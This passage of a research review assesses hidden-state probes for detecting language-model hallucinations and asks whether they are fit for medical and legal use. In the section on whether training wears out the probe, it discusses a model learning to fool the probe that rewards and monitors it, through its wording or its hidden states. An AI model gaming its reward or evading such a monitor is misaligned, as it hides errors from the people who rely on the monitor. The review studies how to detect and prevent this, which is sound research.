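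Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured this effect with a control that compares the words of the false answer with those of the reference answer and uses no language model. Its AUC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on a medical set and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Word choice alone could therefore explain a probe's score of 0.85 on the legal set. Their own probe, trained on Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same kind of question.

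The answers in the other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, came from models responding freely. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe and Azaria and Mitchell's method both scored 0.91 on HaluBench, but 0.47 and 0.46 on RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark for detectors that read activations.

*Grounding Probes* contradicts that conclusion, reporting AUCs of 0.88 to 0.89 on the same dataset. A likely reason for the difference is the amount of training data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a probe with more than 49,000 weights on 400 RAGTruth answers and tested it on 100. With so few test answers, an AUC near 0.5 is uncertain by about 0.12 either way. That is too little to explain the gap between 0.5 and 0.88, but enough to make a ranking of the detectors on RAGTruth mostly noise.

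The text of their paper also doesn't match its main table in two places. They write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table has one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. They describe the word-comparison control as near chance on HaluBench, but the table gives 0.77. If 0.77 is right, wording may explain part of the probes' 0.91 there too. The individual scores need confirmation, but the control is a good idea and easy to copy.

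Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this idea into a general measure. The floor is the score that simple inputs such as the text can achieve alone, and the ceiling is the best score that all the available information allows. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Dubanowska and colleagues' results on RAGTruth, the task rule sets a baseline of 0.71, and a perfect detector would score 1. The linear probe scores 0.80, which covers about 29% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, and ReDeEP scores 0.75, which covers about 12%. Garg re-examined four influential studies of what language models represent, including one on truth. Some of their claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others.

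### Recall or truth

Even on a sound benchmark, a probe may detect that the model lacks knowledge rather than that a statement is false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes mostly detect missing knowledge. A model with no information about an obscure person called Brenda Johnston may write that she was born in Portland. The same model may write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the city often appears near his name in the training data. It retrieves "Chicago" in much the same way as it retrieves true facts about him.

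To test this, they had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 short prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". It got 3,506 right. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error *associated*, meaning tied to what the model had learned about the name. There were 1,406 associated errors, and they called the other 7,381 *unassociated*.

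They then trained separate detectors to distinguish each type of error from correct answers. The table shows the AUCs.

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

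The two scores below 0.5 come from simple measures that do not use a probe. The probes on hidden states scored 0.65 and 0.69, so hidden states contain some information about associated errors that the answer's probability lacks. But a probe with an AUC of 0.69 would miss many errors or raise many false alarms.

Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. They made up 1% of answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views and 14% of answers about those with the most. About half the answers in the most viewed group were wrong, and nearly three in ten of those wrong answers were associated errors. Doctors and lawyers often ask about common drugs and leading cases, so this weakness could matter a great deal to them.

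The way Cheang and colleagues defined the two groups partly explains the difference. Their associated errors were the wrong answers that most resembled correct ones in how strongly they depended on the name, so these were bound to be hard to detect. However, when they disturbed the hidden states of the name and of the last token, associated errors again behaved like correct answers. The experiment also used only short prompts, and a long answer might give the probe more information.

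The favourable results do not refute their argument. When a detector faces two types of error, its overall AUC is the average of its AUCs on each, weighted by how common they are. About 16% of Llama 3 8B's errors were associated, so a detector with the last-token scores in the table would have an AUC of

0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 ≈ 0.89

That is close to what Obeso and colleagues report for long answers, so their probes could be poor at detecting associated errors without the headline score showing it. The 0.89 is also somewhat optimistic, because a single probe trained on both types did worse on unassociated errors than one trained on those alone.

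The MATH results are some evidence against the recall theory, because many wrong solutions come from a bad step rather than a missing fact. But on MATH the probes may be detecting general uncertainty, and for the 8B model the linear probe did no better than semantic entropy.

Confident errors may make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that when models learn to admit uncertainty, the remaining errors are mostly confident ones, which methods based on the output's uncertainty are least able to detect. In the example above, suppose the model learned to decline three quarters of the questions that led to its unassociated errors. Associated errors would then make up 43% of the remaining errors, and without any change to the detector, its AUC would fall from 0.89 to 0.83.

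Servedio and colleagues found that probes are also weak in nearly the opposite case, on questions that a model answers inconsistently. In both cases, the model produces right and wrong answers in the same way, by guessing on these questions and by confident recall in the other case, so the probe has little to distinguish them by.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways that no single cause can explain their results.

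| Source | False against | What gets a score | Training answers | AUC, familiar | AUC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues, 70B | World | Entity (whole solution on MATH) | About 25,000 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.86–0.88 |
| *Grounding Probes* | Document | Whole answer, all tokens | 15,090 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.64–0.94 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | Document | Whole answer, last token | Under 3,000 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
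| Hussain and Kantarcioglu, trained on HaluBench | Mixed | Whole answer, all tokens | About 400 | 0.80 | 0.48–0.60 |

Probes transfer better when they are trained on more data. Variety probably matters at least as much as quantity, because a probe trained on a thousand topics cannot rely on patterns specific to one. The gains from joint training in *The Confidence Manifold* are the clearest evidence for this.

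A probe trained with one label per answer can use anything that differs between good and bad answers as a shortcut, including length and format. When each entity has its own label, true and false examples come from the same answer and share its length, topic and style. This removes many shortcuts, but not all. For instance, exact page numbers may be false more often than country names, so a probe could still use the type of entity as a shortcut.

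A probe's usefulness also depends on whether claims are checked against facts about the world or against a source document. If hidden states mainly reflect recall, they should be more useful for checking facts about the world, since a model can recall a fact correctly and still add it to a summary of a document that doesn't mention it. A probe trained on one kind of error may therefore not work on the other.

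Researchers would have to vary these factors one at a time to find out how much each contributes. For example, they could train two probes on the same answers, one with entity labels and the other with whole-answer labels.

### False relations and faulty reasoning

Obeso and colleagues say the main conceptual limit of their method is false relations between real things. The longer phrases their annotator marked cover some such errors, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", where the academy is real but the election may not be. The probes also learned to flag some of these errors. In one legal answer, both the annotator and the probe flagged the invented detail "at his residence in San Diego".

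These examples show that a probe can detect some relational errors, but not how many. The test on long answers scores only the spans that the annotator marked, so a false relation that the annotator overlooked cannot count as a miss. To measure recall on relational errors, a builder needs experts to mark every false sentence, including those in which all the names and dates are right. The builder then needs to report the results for those sentences separately.

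Faulty reasoning is even harder to detect. Suppose a model writes that the time limit for a claim is three years, that the injury happened in March 2021, and that a claim filed in May 2023 is therefore too late. The limit and both dates may be correct, but the conclusion is wrong. A lawyer who relied on it could give up a valid claim.

In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on this kind of error. They collected more than 10,000 chains of reasoning, averaging 18 to 32 sentences, from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claude 4.5 gave each sentence two labels, one for whether it introduced an error and one for whether the reasoning so far had gone wrong.

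The labels can differ. Suppose a model is working out how old Marie Curie was when she won her first Nobel Prize, in December 1903. It writes that she was born in 1868, that she won in 1903 and that 1903 − 1868 = 35. Only the first statement is false, since she was born in November 1867, but it makes the calculated age wrong.

Lu and colleagues trained one probe for each label. They represented each sentence as a weighted average of its tokens' hidden states. The last token had about 2.7 times the weight of the first, because later tokens carry more of the sentence's meaning. The second probe also took the first probe's score as an input. The table shows the AUCs.

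| Model | Error in this sentence | Whole chain wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | 0.93 | 0.92 |

For Llama, the probe was much better at detecting bad sentences than bad final results. This is plausible because a model can correct an early mistake or repeat it to the end. The score for the whole chain rose quickly after an error and fell only after several correct sentences.

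The probes also became worse at distinguishing new errors as the reasoning went on. For Llama, AUC fell from about 0.89 in the first third of a chain to 0.82 in the last. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the probes caught more than 80% of the errors in the last third and only about a third of those in the first. Errors were rarer early on, and the probes gave them lower scores. Stopping a chain before it goes wrong would therefore require a lower threshold at the start.

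These scores may be somewhat too high because Claude took into account whether the final answer was right when labelling, and Lu and colleagues removed chains whose labels broke their consistency rules, which probably included some of the most confusing cases. The probes were also trained and tested on similar questions, so the experiment shows that reasoning errors leave traces in hidden states, but not that a probe trained on entities will find them. The MATH results are evidence that such a probe can find reasoning errors, but only in mathematics, so legal and clinical reasoning need separate tests.

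### Tests to run before trusting a probe

Each test below compares the probe's score on new material with its score on familiar material. With 200 false and 200 true entities in each set, an AUC of 0.85 is uncertain by about 0.04 either way. A test of this size would reliably detect a drop of 0.10 but not one of 0.02.

| Test | What failure would show |
|---|---|
| Rank the same answers by length, task or wording alone | If this does nearly as well, the probe may be using the same shortcut |
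| Leave whole topics out of training, with their people, drugs and cases | The probe has memorised facts |
| Leave out one task, such as summaries | The probe recognises the task instead of the error |
| Negate and rephrase statements | The probe follows the wording, and another layer may work better |
| Score answers from another model or a newer version | The probe depends on one model's habits |
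| Run the model with the precision and settings planned for real use | The scores do not survive the change in software |
| Score errors about well-known subjects separately | The probe detects missing knowledge and overlooks confident errors |
| Score false sentences in which every name and date is real | The probe misses false relations |
| Score reasoning with correct facts and a wrong conclusion | The probe checks the facts but not the steps |
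| Replace the annotating model's labels with experts' labels | The probe has learned the annotator's mistakes |

The text-only comparison should come first, because it takes minutes and can show that a good score means little. For medicine and law, the test on well-known subjects is the next most important. Users are unlikely to question a confident statement about a familiar drug or case, and the evidence for probes is weakest on such statements.

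When a probe fails on new material, its AUC helps to identify the remedy. An AUC far below 0.5 means that the hidden states contain a signal but the probe's scores are reversed, so more varied training data or a different layer may fix it. An AUC near 0.5 is ambiguous, but training a new probe on a few hundred labelled examples of the new material can help to find the cause. If the new probe works, the old one had learned the wrong direction. If it also fails, either it needs more examples or the model's hidden states don't contain the information, and it is safer to check the model's output against an outside source.

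## Acting on a warning

When a probe flags part of an answer, a system can highlight the text, decline to answer, look the fact up, or have the model withdraw or correct its statement. Declining removes most wrong answers to short questions but also about half of the correct ones. Correction produced the largest reported improvement, cutting one model's hallucinations by 58%, but many errors remained and the model sometimes withdrew true statements.

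### Highlighting doubtful text

Highlighting suspect tokens leaves the answer unchanged and lets the reader decide what to check. Obeso and colleagues illustrate this with a legal answer in which the yellow shading on a token gets stronger as its probe score rises. Tokens that score below 0.4 have no shading.

In the earlier example of an answer with 60 entities and six errors, the LoRA probe would highlight about ten entities. A reader who checked only those would find about four errors in a sixth of the time needed to check all 60. The other 50 entities would still contain about two errors, and *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may assume unhighlighted text has been checked. Its detector relies on uncertainty, so this risk is greatest for false claims that a model repeats every time it answers. The interface should state that the unhighlighted text is unchecked.

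User studies suggest that a confidence score alone does not help readers much. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions. People still could not tell which of several similarly scored answers were wrong. In another experiment, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on incorrect ones. A highlight that links to a source is therefore probably more useful than a percentage.

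For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 people to mark anything doubtful in long answers about people, events and science. The readers distrusted very specific details, and those who knew little about a topic tended to doubt the whole text instead of particular points. Readers also questioned how facts fitted together, and highlighting single entities does not show those connections well.

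The researchers then built a tool that ranks doubtful passages, explains the concern about each and suggests what to do. In a small test with 18 people, readers checked text more efficiently with this tool than with plain confidence cues, and reported a lower workload. The test had no condition without cues, so it doesn't show whether highlights alone are better than no highlights. A hospital or law firm would have to test that with its own staff.

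### Declining to answer

In selective answering, the system declines to answer when its estimated risk of error is too high. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using LoRA probes with the KL penalty at 0.50. If any token's score passed the threshold, the system stopped writing and replied with something like "I don't know".

With no monitoring, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and answered under 30% of those correctly. At lower thresholds, it attempted fewer questions but answered a larger share of those correctly. At a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19% and got 50% of those right. The table gives the results at that threshold as percentages of all questions.

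| Model | Correct, unmonitored | Wrong, unmonitored | Correct, monitored | Wrong, monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2 | 54.9 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 8.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.5 | 24.0 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 | 54.4 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.4 | 75.0 | 1.3 | 9.9 |

For Llama 3.3 70B, monitoring removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider losing about half the correct answers impractical for real use.

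On TriviaQA, a similar probe for the same model caught 95% of wrong answers and flagged 10% of correct ones. SimpleQA is harder, and the TriviaQA test left out questions that the model answered inconsistently. Any token in the response can also trigger the stopping rule, whereas the TriviaQA test scored only the answer itself.

The right threshold depends on *c*, the cost of a wrong answer relative to the value of a correct one. Answering is worthwhile when the probability of error *p* satisfies

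1 − p > c × p, or p < 1 / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should decline to answer whenever *p*, the probability that its answer is wrong, is above 0.2. This rule works only if the probe's scores match real error rates, and on SimpleQA they did not. Answers were accepted if they scored below 0.5, so more than half of the accepted answers should have been correct, but for Qwen2.5-7B only 11% were. A builder should therefore choose the threshold using labelled answers to the kind of question the system will receive.

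Monitoring can also make a model much less harmful without making it useful. With *c* at 4, Llama 3.3 70B's score per 100 questions improves from about −198 to −28, which is still worse than the 0 a system would score by declining every question. For questions this hard, a hospital would do better to have the model consult a reference source than answer from memory.

Stopping at the first flag is also unsuitable for long answers, because almost all of them would contain at least one false alarm. A system could instead withhold only the flagged sentence, but it would have to delay the text slightly so that the probe could score each sentence before the user saw it.

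*Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) works on short segments of an answer. It scores each candidate token with a fixed formula that combines the token's probability with how similar its hidden state is to those of earlier tokens. The system keeps segments that score above 0.75, rewrites those between 0.55 and 0.75, and discards the rest. If the assembled answer is still too weak, it returns "cannot answer". With Llama 3.1 8B, the average F1 against reference answers rose from 28 to 51 on seven sets of questions, most of which came with a source document. The formula is not trained on true and false statements, so a false name that is probable and fits the context could easily pass.

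### Estimating risk before the answer begins

A probe can also estimate the risk of hallucination from the model's hidden states for the question, before the model writes anything. The system could then decline to answer, search for documents or pass the question to a stronger model.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, trained such probes on five models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. They labeled each question with the share of ten sampled answers that were wrong, so a question the model got wrong seven times was labeled 0.7. A label from a single answer would be 0 or 1, partly by luck. They proved that this share has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate of the model's error probability. Training on these labels instead of single-answer labels raised the average AUC on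 SQuAD from 0.75 to 0.78.

The table shows average AUCs across the five models. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts.

| Questions | Model's stated confidence | Probe before the answer | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Natural Questions | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Waiting for the answer adds almost nothing on Natural Questions, which has short answers. It helps more on HotpotQA, because some mistakes happen while the model combines the facts. The HotpotQA figures may contain a copying error, since several are identical to two decimal places for probes trained with different labels.

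*Detection Without Correction* also found that the signal was strongest just before the answer in some models, but it was weak. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUC was 0.63 at that point, compared with 0.75 for the probabilities of the finished answer.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev did not test whether their scores improve decisions about whether to decline or search. Each score also covers a whole question, which limits its use for a request such as a legal memo, where the answer may contain dozens of facts with very different risks. A system could use the early score to decide whether to search, then use a token-level probe to decide which parts of the answer to check.

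### Looking up what the probe flags

In the answer with 60 entities, checking only the flagged ones would mean searching for about ten instead of all 60. If the search performed as well as Obeso and colleagues' labelling system did on planted errors, it would confirm about 3.5 of the four errors the probe caught and wrongly reject about one true entity. Around 80% of the remaining warnings would be correct, compared with 45% for the probe alone.

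The calculation assumes that the probe and the search make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if the probe was trained on labels from a similar search system. Search also cannot recover errors that the probe missed, and overall recall would fall from 72% to about 58%. Prasad and colleagues propose a related method, in which a more resource-intensive checker takes over when a probe's output is uncertain, but leave testing it to future work.

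### Steering with the probe's direction

An obvious way to correct an error is steering, which pushes the hidden state along the probe's direction while the model writes. It replaces a hidden state **h** with

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

where **v** is the direction and α sets the strength and the sign. The researchers behind *Detection Without Correction* tried this on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, at six strengths each. They used the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers as the direction. Steering did not turn a single wrong answer into a correct one.

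This is weak evidence against steering in general. The probes were poor, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.73, and the researchers changed only one layer at one position. A result of exactly zero is also surprising, because even random changes might correct a few of the hundreds of wrong answers. The steering may have barely affected the text.

Detecting fabrication more accurately does not by itself prevent it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a probe separated invented entities from real ones with an AUC of 1.000, but steering along its direction made fabrication worse. The researchers traced this to a mechanism in the model that copies the entity's name into the output and overwhelms the signal of doubt. A different direction made the model refuse to answer. In four models, the two directions were about 80 degrees apart (cosine 0.12 to 0.20). Turning the steering direction 15 degrees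 towards refusal raised the refusal rate from 13% to 60% on a held-out test, but it did not supply the correct fact.

Steering can also appear to work when it does harm. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into many separate features, on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. One feature distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.81, but steering with it did not improve the model's decisions about when to refuse. Removing 200 features had a large, statistically significant effect, but a check of the answers showed that errors about known entities had risen from 62% to 77% and correct answers had fallen from 8% to zero.

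There is some evidence that probes can also help correct errors. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) used probe scores to adjust the weight of each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention step. This made the models better at judging whether statements from HaluEval were truthful. But judging a statement is easier than writing a true one, and most of HaluEval's labels can be predicted from wording alone. A builder should therefore not assume that a direction that detects errors can also correct them.

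### Having the model correct itself

RLFR, short for reinforcement learning from feature rewards, asks the model to respond to the warning in words. Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, published it in February 2026 and tested it on Gemma 3 12B. It uses four probes, which they trained on the original model's hidden states:

1. The localisation probe finds the entities.
2. The classification probe flags an entity if its score is at least 0.7.
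3. The model then sees the flagged entity in a separate prompt and chooses to maintain, retract or correct it. For example, after writing that Babe Ruth won 12 World Series titles, the trained model added "actually, let me check that" and changed the number to seven.
4. A retraction probe or a correction probe scores the response, and this score provides most of the reward in training.

The original Gemma model also checks whether each response is readable and specific, so vague or garbled text receives little or no reward. Retractions have a lower maximum reward than corrections (0.65 versus 0.95) because they are much easier to get right. Before training, 69% of the model's retractions withdrew the right error, but only 15% of its corrections fixed the error without adding another.

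In use, the system inserts the response after the flagged entity, and the model continues writing from there. In the best-performing version, the model writes 32 responses. The system finds whether most common choice among them is to maintain, retract or correct, then uses the response with the highest probe score for that choice.

The number of hallucinations fell by 58% on about 1,000 test prompts. The table shows the averages per answer.

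| Stage | Hallucinations | Share of the reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, no inserted text | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, responses inserted | 9.6 | 35 |
| After counting resolved errors | 7.4 | 13 |

The 10 points come from the model itself writing fewer false claims, even without the probes. The 35 points come from the effect of inserted corrections on later text. A corrected mistake no longer leads to others, and corrections in the model's answer may also make it less likely to make new ones. Answers also contained about 7% fewer claims, which explains a small part of the drop. The last 13 points are errors that the model resolved, minus true claims that it wrongly challenged.

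Much of the benefit does not need reinforcement learning. With the same monitoring and inserted responses, the original model produced about 31% fewer hallucinations. A developer could try this simpler version, without reinforcement learning, first.

### What the correction system misses

The classification probe had an AUC of 0.94 on held-out data, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had already marked the entities. In live use, with responses inserted, the monitor had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56. Part of the difference comes from the strict threshold of 0.7, which does not affect the AUC. The live system also had to find the entities itself and read the hidden states of the trained model.

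The monitor missed 44% of the hallucinations that the trained model still wrote. The model fixed another 12%, properly retracted 20% and mishandled the remaining 24%. The average answer therefore still contained about 6.5 uncorrected false claims, which is far too many for a medical or legal document that no one checks.

The system also flagged about 0.9 true claims per answer. Before training, the model kept such claims in roughly 30% to 40% of cases, but afterwards it almost never did, probably because keeping a claim earned no reward, even if it was true. Developers could avoid this by including true claims in training and rewarding the model for keeping them.

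False retractions could be serious in legal work. After inventing details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a leading US Supreme Court case on taxation, the model wrote that the case did not seem to exist. Another user asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, also a real case. The model retracted its claim that the case existed, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had written. About 3% of answers went wrong in this way. Prasad and colleagues expect a stronger model and training with inserted responses to solve the problem.

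The 58% reduction also depends on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used web search both to label the training data and to grade the results. As with Claude's labels, the probes may have learned the annotator's mistakes. If so, Gemini would count the removal of true facts as an improvement. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but do not report how often they agreed with Gemini. A test graded by experts would show how much of the reduction is real.

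Other measures changed little. Without inserted responses, the trained model made about as many claims as the original, and Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time. Most benchmark scores changed by about a point or less, although MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

### The cost of the reward

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using probes to score responses for the reward cost about $3,818 in computing over the first 300 training steps. Using Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,064, based on 32,768 responses per step and $35 per 1,000 searches.

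The comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the probes' training data. Gemini checked about five million entities twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 responses. At one search per request, that would cost roughly $58,000. Including this cost reduces the saving from about 90-fold to between five- and sixfold for a single training run, though the same probes can be reused in further runs.

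### Whether training wears out the probe

A model trained with a probe's score as its reward could learn to raise the score without becoming more truthful. It might find wording that the probe scores incorrectly, or change its hidden states so that false statements score like true ones. The probe would then be useless as a monitor, and users could not easily tell.

RLFR blocks the second route during training because the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model. The trained model can affect its reward only through the text it writes. No gradient passes through the probes, so training does not directly adjust the model to change their output. Prasad and colleagues explain that this pushes the model to write better responses instead of hiding its errors. The classification probe determines which claims the model must respond to, but its score is not part of the reward.

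To test whether training had made the reward probes less reliable, they used the probes to select responses, applying them first to the trained model's hidden states and then to the original model's. The success rates were almost identical. In one training run, 22.6% of caught errors were fixed in both cases, while 32.0% were properly retracted using the trained model's hidden states and 32.6% using the original's. The probes therefore still rank responses in much the same way. Success rates as judged by Gemini also rose during training, so the model does not seem to have merely learned to score well on the probes.

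The monitor's own results are more mixed. Its recall fell from about 62% to 61% over training without inserted responses, and from 62% to 56% with them. The errors that remain after earlier corrections may be harder to detect, but the monitor may also have become somewhat less effective. Training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might teach the model to evade the probes.

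Other research supports training the model without passing gradients through the probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable under this condition, even when its score is used as a reward. It also cites work by Nabi (2026) in which training kept the information in the hidden states but rotated the direction that carried it. The old probe could fail after such a change, but a newly fitted one would still work.

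A builder should measure the monitor's recall on newly labelled answers after every round of model training. If recall has dropped, fitting a new probe to the updated model will show whether the signal has moved within the model's activations or disappeared.

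## Deciding whether a probe is good enough for medical or legal use

No probe with published results is good enough for a doctor or lawyer to trust the text it leaves unflagged. On medical answers, the best probe misses about three in ten false entities when it wrongly flags one in ten correct ones. For law, the main study covers yes-or-no predictions about court cases, not written advice. A probe can still help a reviewer decide what to check first, but a hospital or law firm has to test it on its own material. Showing with 95% confidence that a probe misses fewer than 5% of false statements takes a test with at least 59 false statements, and with exactly 59 the probe has to catch them all.

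### Medical answers

The most relevant results come from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations in which laypeople and health professionals ask a model about health. Obeso and colleagues used it only for testing. They left out refusals and any conversations that were multi-turn or not in English, and scored 1,500 answers from each of two Llama models.

| Detector | AUC, 8B | AUC, 70B | R@0.1, 8B | R@0.1, 70B |
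|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Entropy | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear probe | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The probes did as well here as on LongFact, while the AUCs of the uncertainty methods were 0.06 to 0.11 lower. The probes hadn't been trained on these questions, but their training data, LongFact++, includes medical topics. Claude labelled these answers too, so a test with clinicians' labels could give a lower score.

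Entity scores also leave out some dangerous errors that contain no false name or number. In the answer about the woman with mania after childbirth, Llama 3.3 70B also wrote that lithium is generally considered compatible with breastfeeding, which Obeso and colleagues say overstates the drug's safety. They consider a recall of about 70% too low for high-stakes use.

Mrykhin and Malykh (August 2026) tested probes on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from professional medical exams. The AUC of a linear probe rose from 0.51 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.74 for the 32B model, and their inserted vectors raised the 32B model's AUC to 0.84. But when they trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on trivia and maths and tested them on MedQA, the AUCs were 0.51 and 0.53, barely better than guessing. The probes that did well on HealthBench were trained on far more varied data.

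*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.77 to 0.86 for probes on four open models, three of them specialised in medicine. The probes read activations just before the answer began. The general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the lowest error rate (21%, against 45% to 57% for the others) and the highest AUC. Steering the neurons that best revealed errors did not reliably prevent those errors.

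In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested how changes in the input affect a medical probe's performance. They paired each of 500 MedQA questions with a right and a wrong answer, then had Claude rewrite each question-answer pair in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and an online chat. The probes read the hidden states of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters as each model judged whether the answer was correct. The probes' average AUC was 0.775 on the textbook wording.

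| Change from the training data | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | −0.03 |
| Other writing styles | −0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | −0.12 |
| MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | −0.21 |

Clinical notes were the hardest style for all four models, which is a concern for hospital use. On the Indian exams, AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting those questions in MedQA's format did not help, so Mishra and colleagues suspect that the exams' wrong answers are harder to recognise. On 84 questions that patients had posted online, AUC was about 0.7 for the two larger models and 0.54 and 0.61 for the two smaller ones.

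The probes did at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones for every combination of model and question style. For Qwen2.5-7B and patient-style questions, the AUC was 0.88 on rare diseases and 0.75 on common ones. This fits the concern that probes miss confident errors about familiar subjects, although Mishra and colleagues suggest that the distinctive vocabulary of rare diseases may explain the difference.

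For the two larger models, a probe did no better than asking the model whether the answer was correct and using the probability of "yes". This method did much worse in *Grounding Probes*, where models had to check whole answers against a document. Mishra and colleagues conclude that probes with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.80 are not good enough for monitoring advice to patients.

### Legal answers

There is much less evidence for law. A quarter of the LongFact++ test prompts are about landmark US court cases, but Obeso and colleagues do not give a separate score for them. On the whole test set, the LoRA probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.93 and an R@0.1 of 0.78.

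In *Peeking Inside LLMs*, Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026) trained small neural networks to detect wrong predictions about court cases. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters read case documents and predicted in one word whether India's Supreme Court accepted an appeal, in what the paper describes as bail cases, or whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. Each detector read the model's internal activations for the first token of its answer.

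Most of the detectors had AUCs above 0.85. For Llama 3.1 8B on the Indian cases, one detector caught 85% of the wrong predictions but also rejected 34% of the correct ones. Out of every 100 cases, the model alone got 55 right and 45 wrong. With the detector, it got about 37 right and 7 wrong and declined the rest.

These results are weaker than they look. The detector's AUC was 0.95 on cases held out from the training set, but it probably did worse on the separate test cases, where catching 85% of errors with 34% false alarms is more typical of an AUC around 0.85. The models also predicted only 54% to 61% of the European cases correctly, less than the 66% they would have got by always answering "violation".

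When a question has only two possible answers, a detector can also find errors by learning to predict the outcome. When Santra and colleagues reversed every prediction the detector rejected, accuracy on the Indian cases rose from 55% to 75%. The detector may therefore have learned to predict which appeals succeed, which would not help it find a false statement in a legal memo.

Written legal advice can contain many kinds of error that nobody has tested a probe on. Of the 27 error types that Zhou and colleagues list, only one is citing a source that does not exist. A probe trained on entities might also catch a wrong paragraph number, deadline or court. It cannot flag an exception or a fact that the model left out, and it may miss a real case applied to the wrong situation. On average, 68% of the agents' runs with correct final answers still contained at least one error of legal substance.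 The list comes from Chinese law, so it may lack errors typical of common-law systems, such as treating a persuasive precedent as binding.

There appears to be no published field trial of a probe with doctors or lawyers at work. Experiments are scarce even on hallucinations in healthcare generally. A scoping review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, included 21 sources, only five of them empirical studies. A field trial would have to measure whether reviewers with a probe find more errors, and how long they take. The study of 15 clinics in Nairobi shows that such trials are feasible, although its tool commented on clinicians' decisions instead of monitoring a model.

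### When the model is closed

Hospitals and law firms that use closed models can pass the finished text through a second, open model and probe that model instead. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) call this second model an observer. The observer processes a source document followed by the text to check, and a linear probe reads its hidden state at the final full stop.

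With Gemma 2 9B as the observer, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news summaries. On short stories whose last sentence contradicted the plot, such as a bald character going for a haircut, it scored 0.75, or 0.84 with the larger Gemma 2 27B as the observer. Language models wrote the false sentences on request, so the news scores in particular are probably too optimistic.

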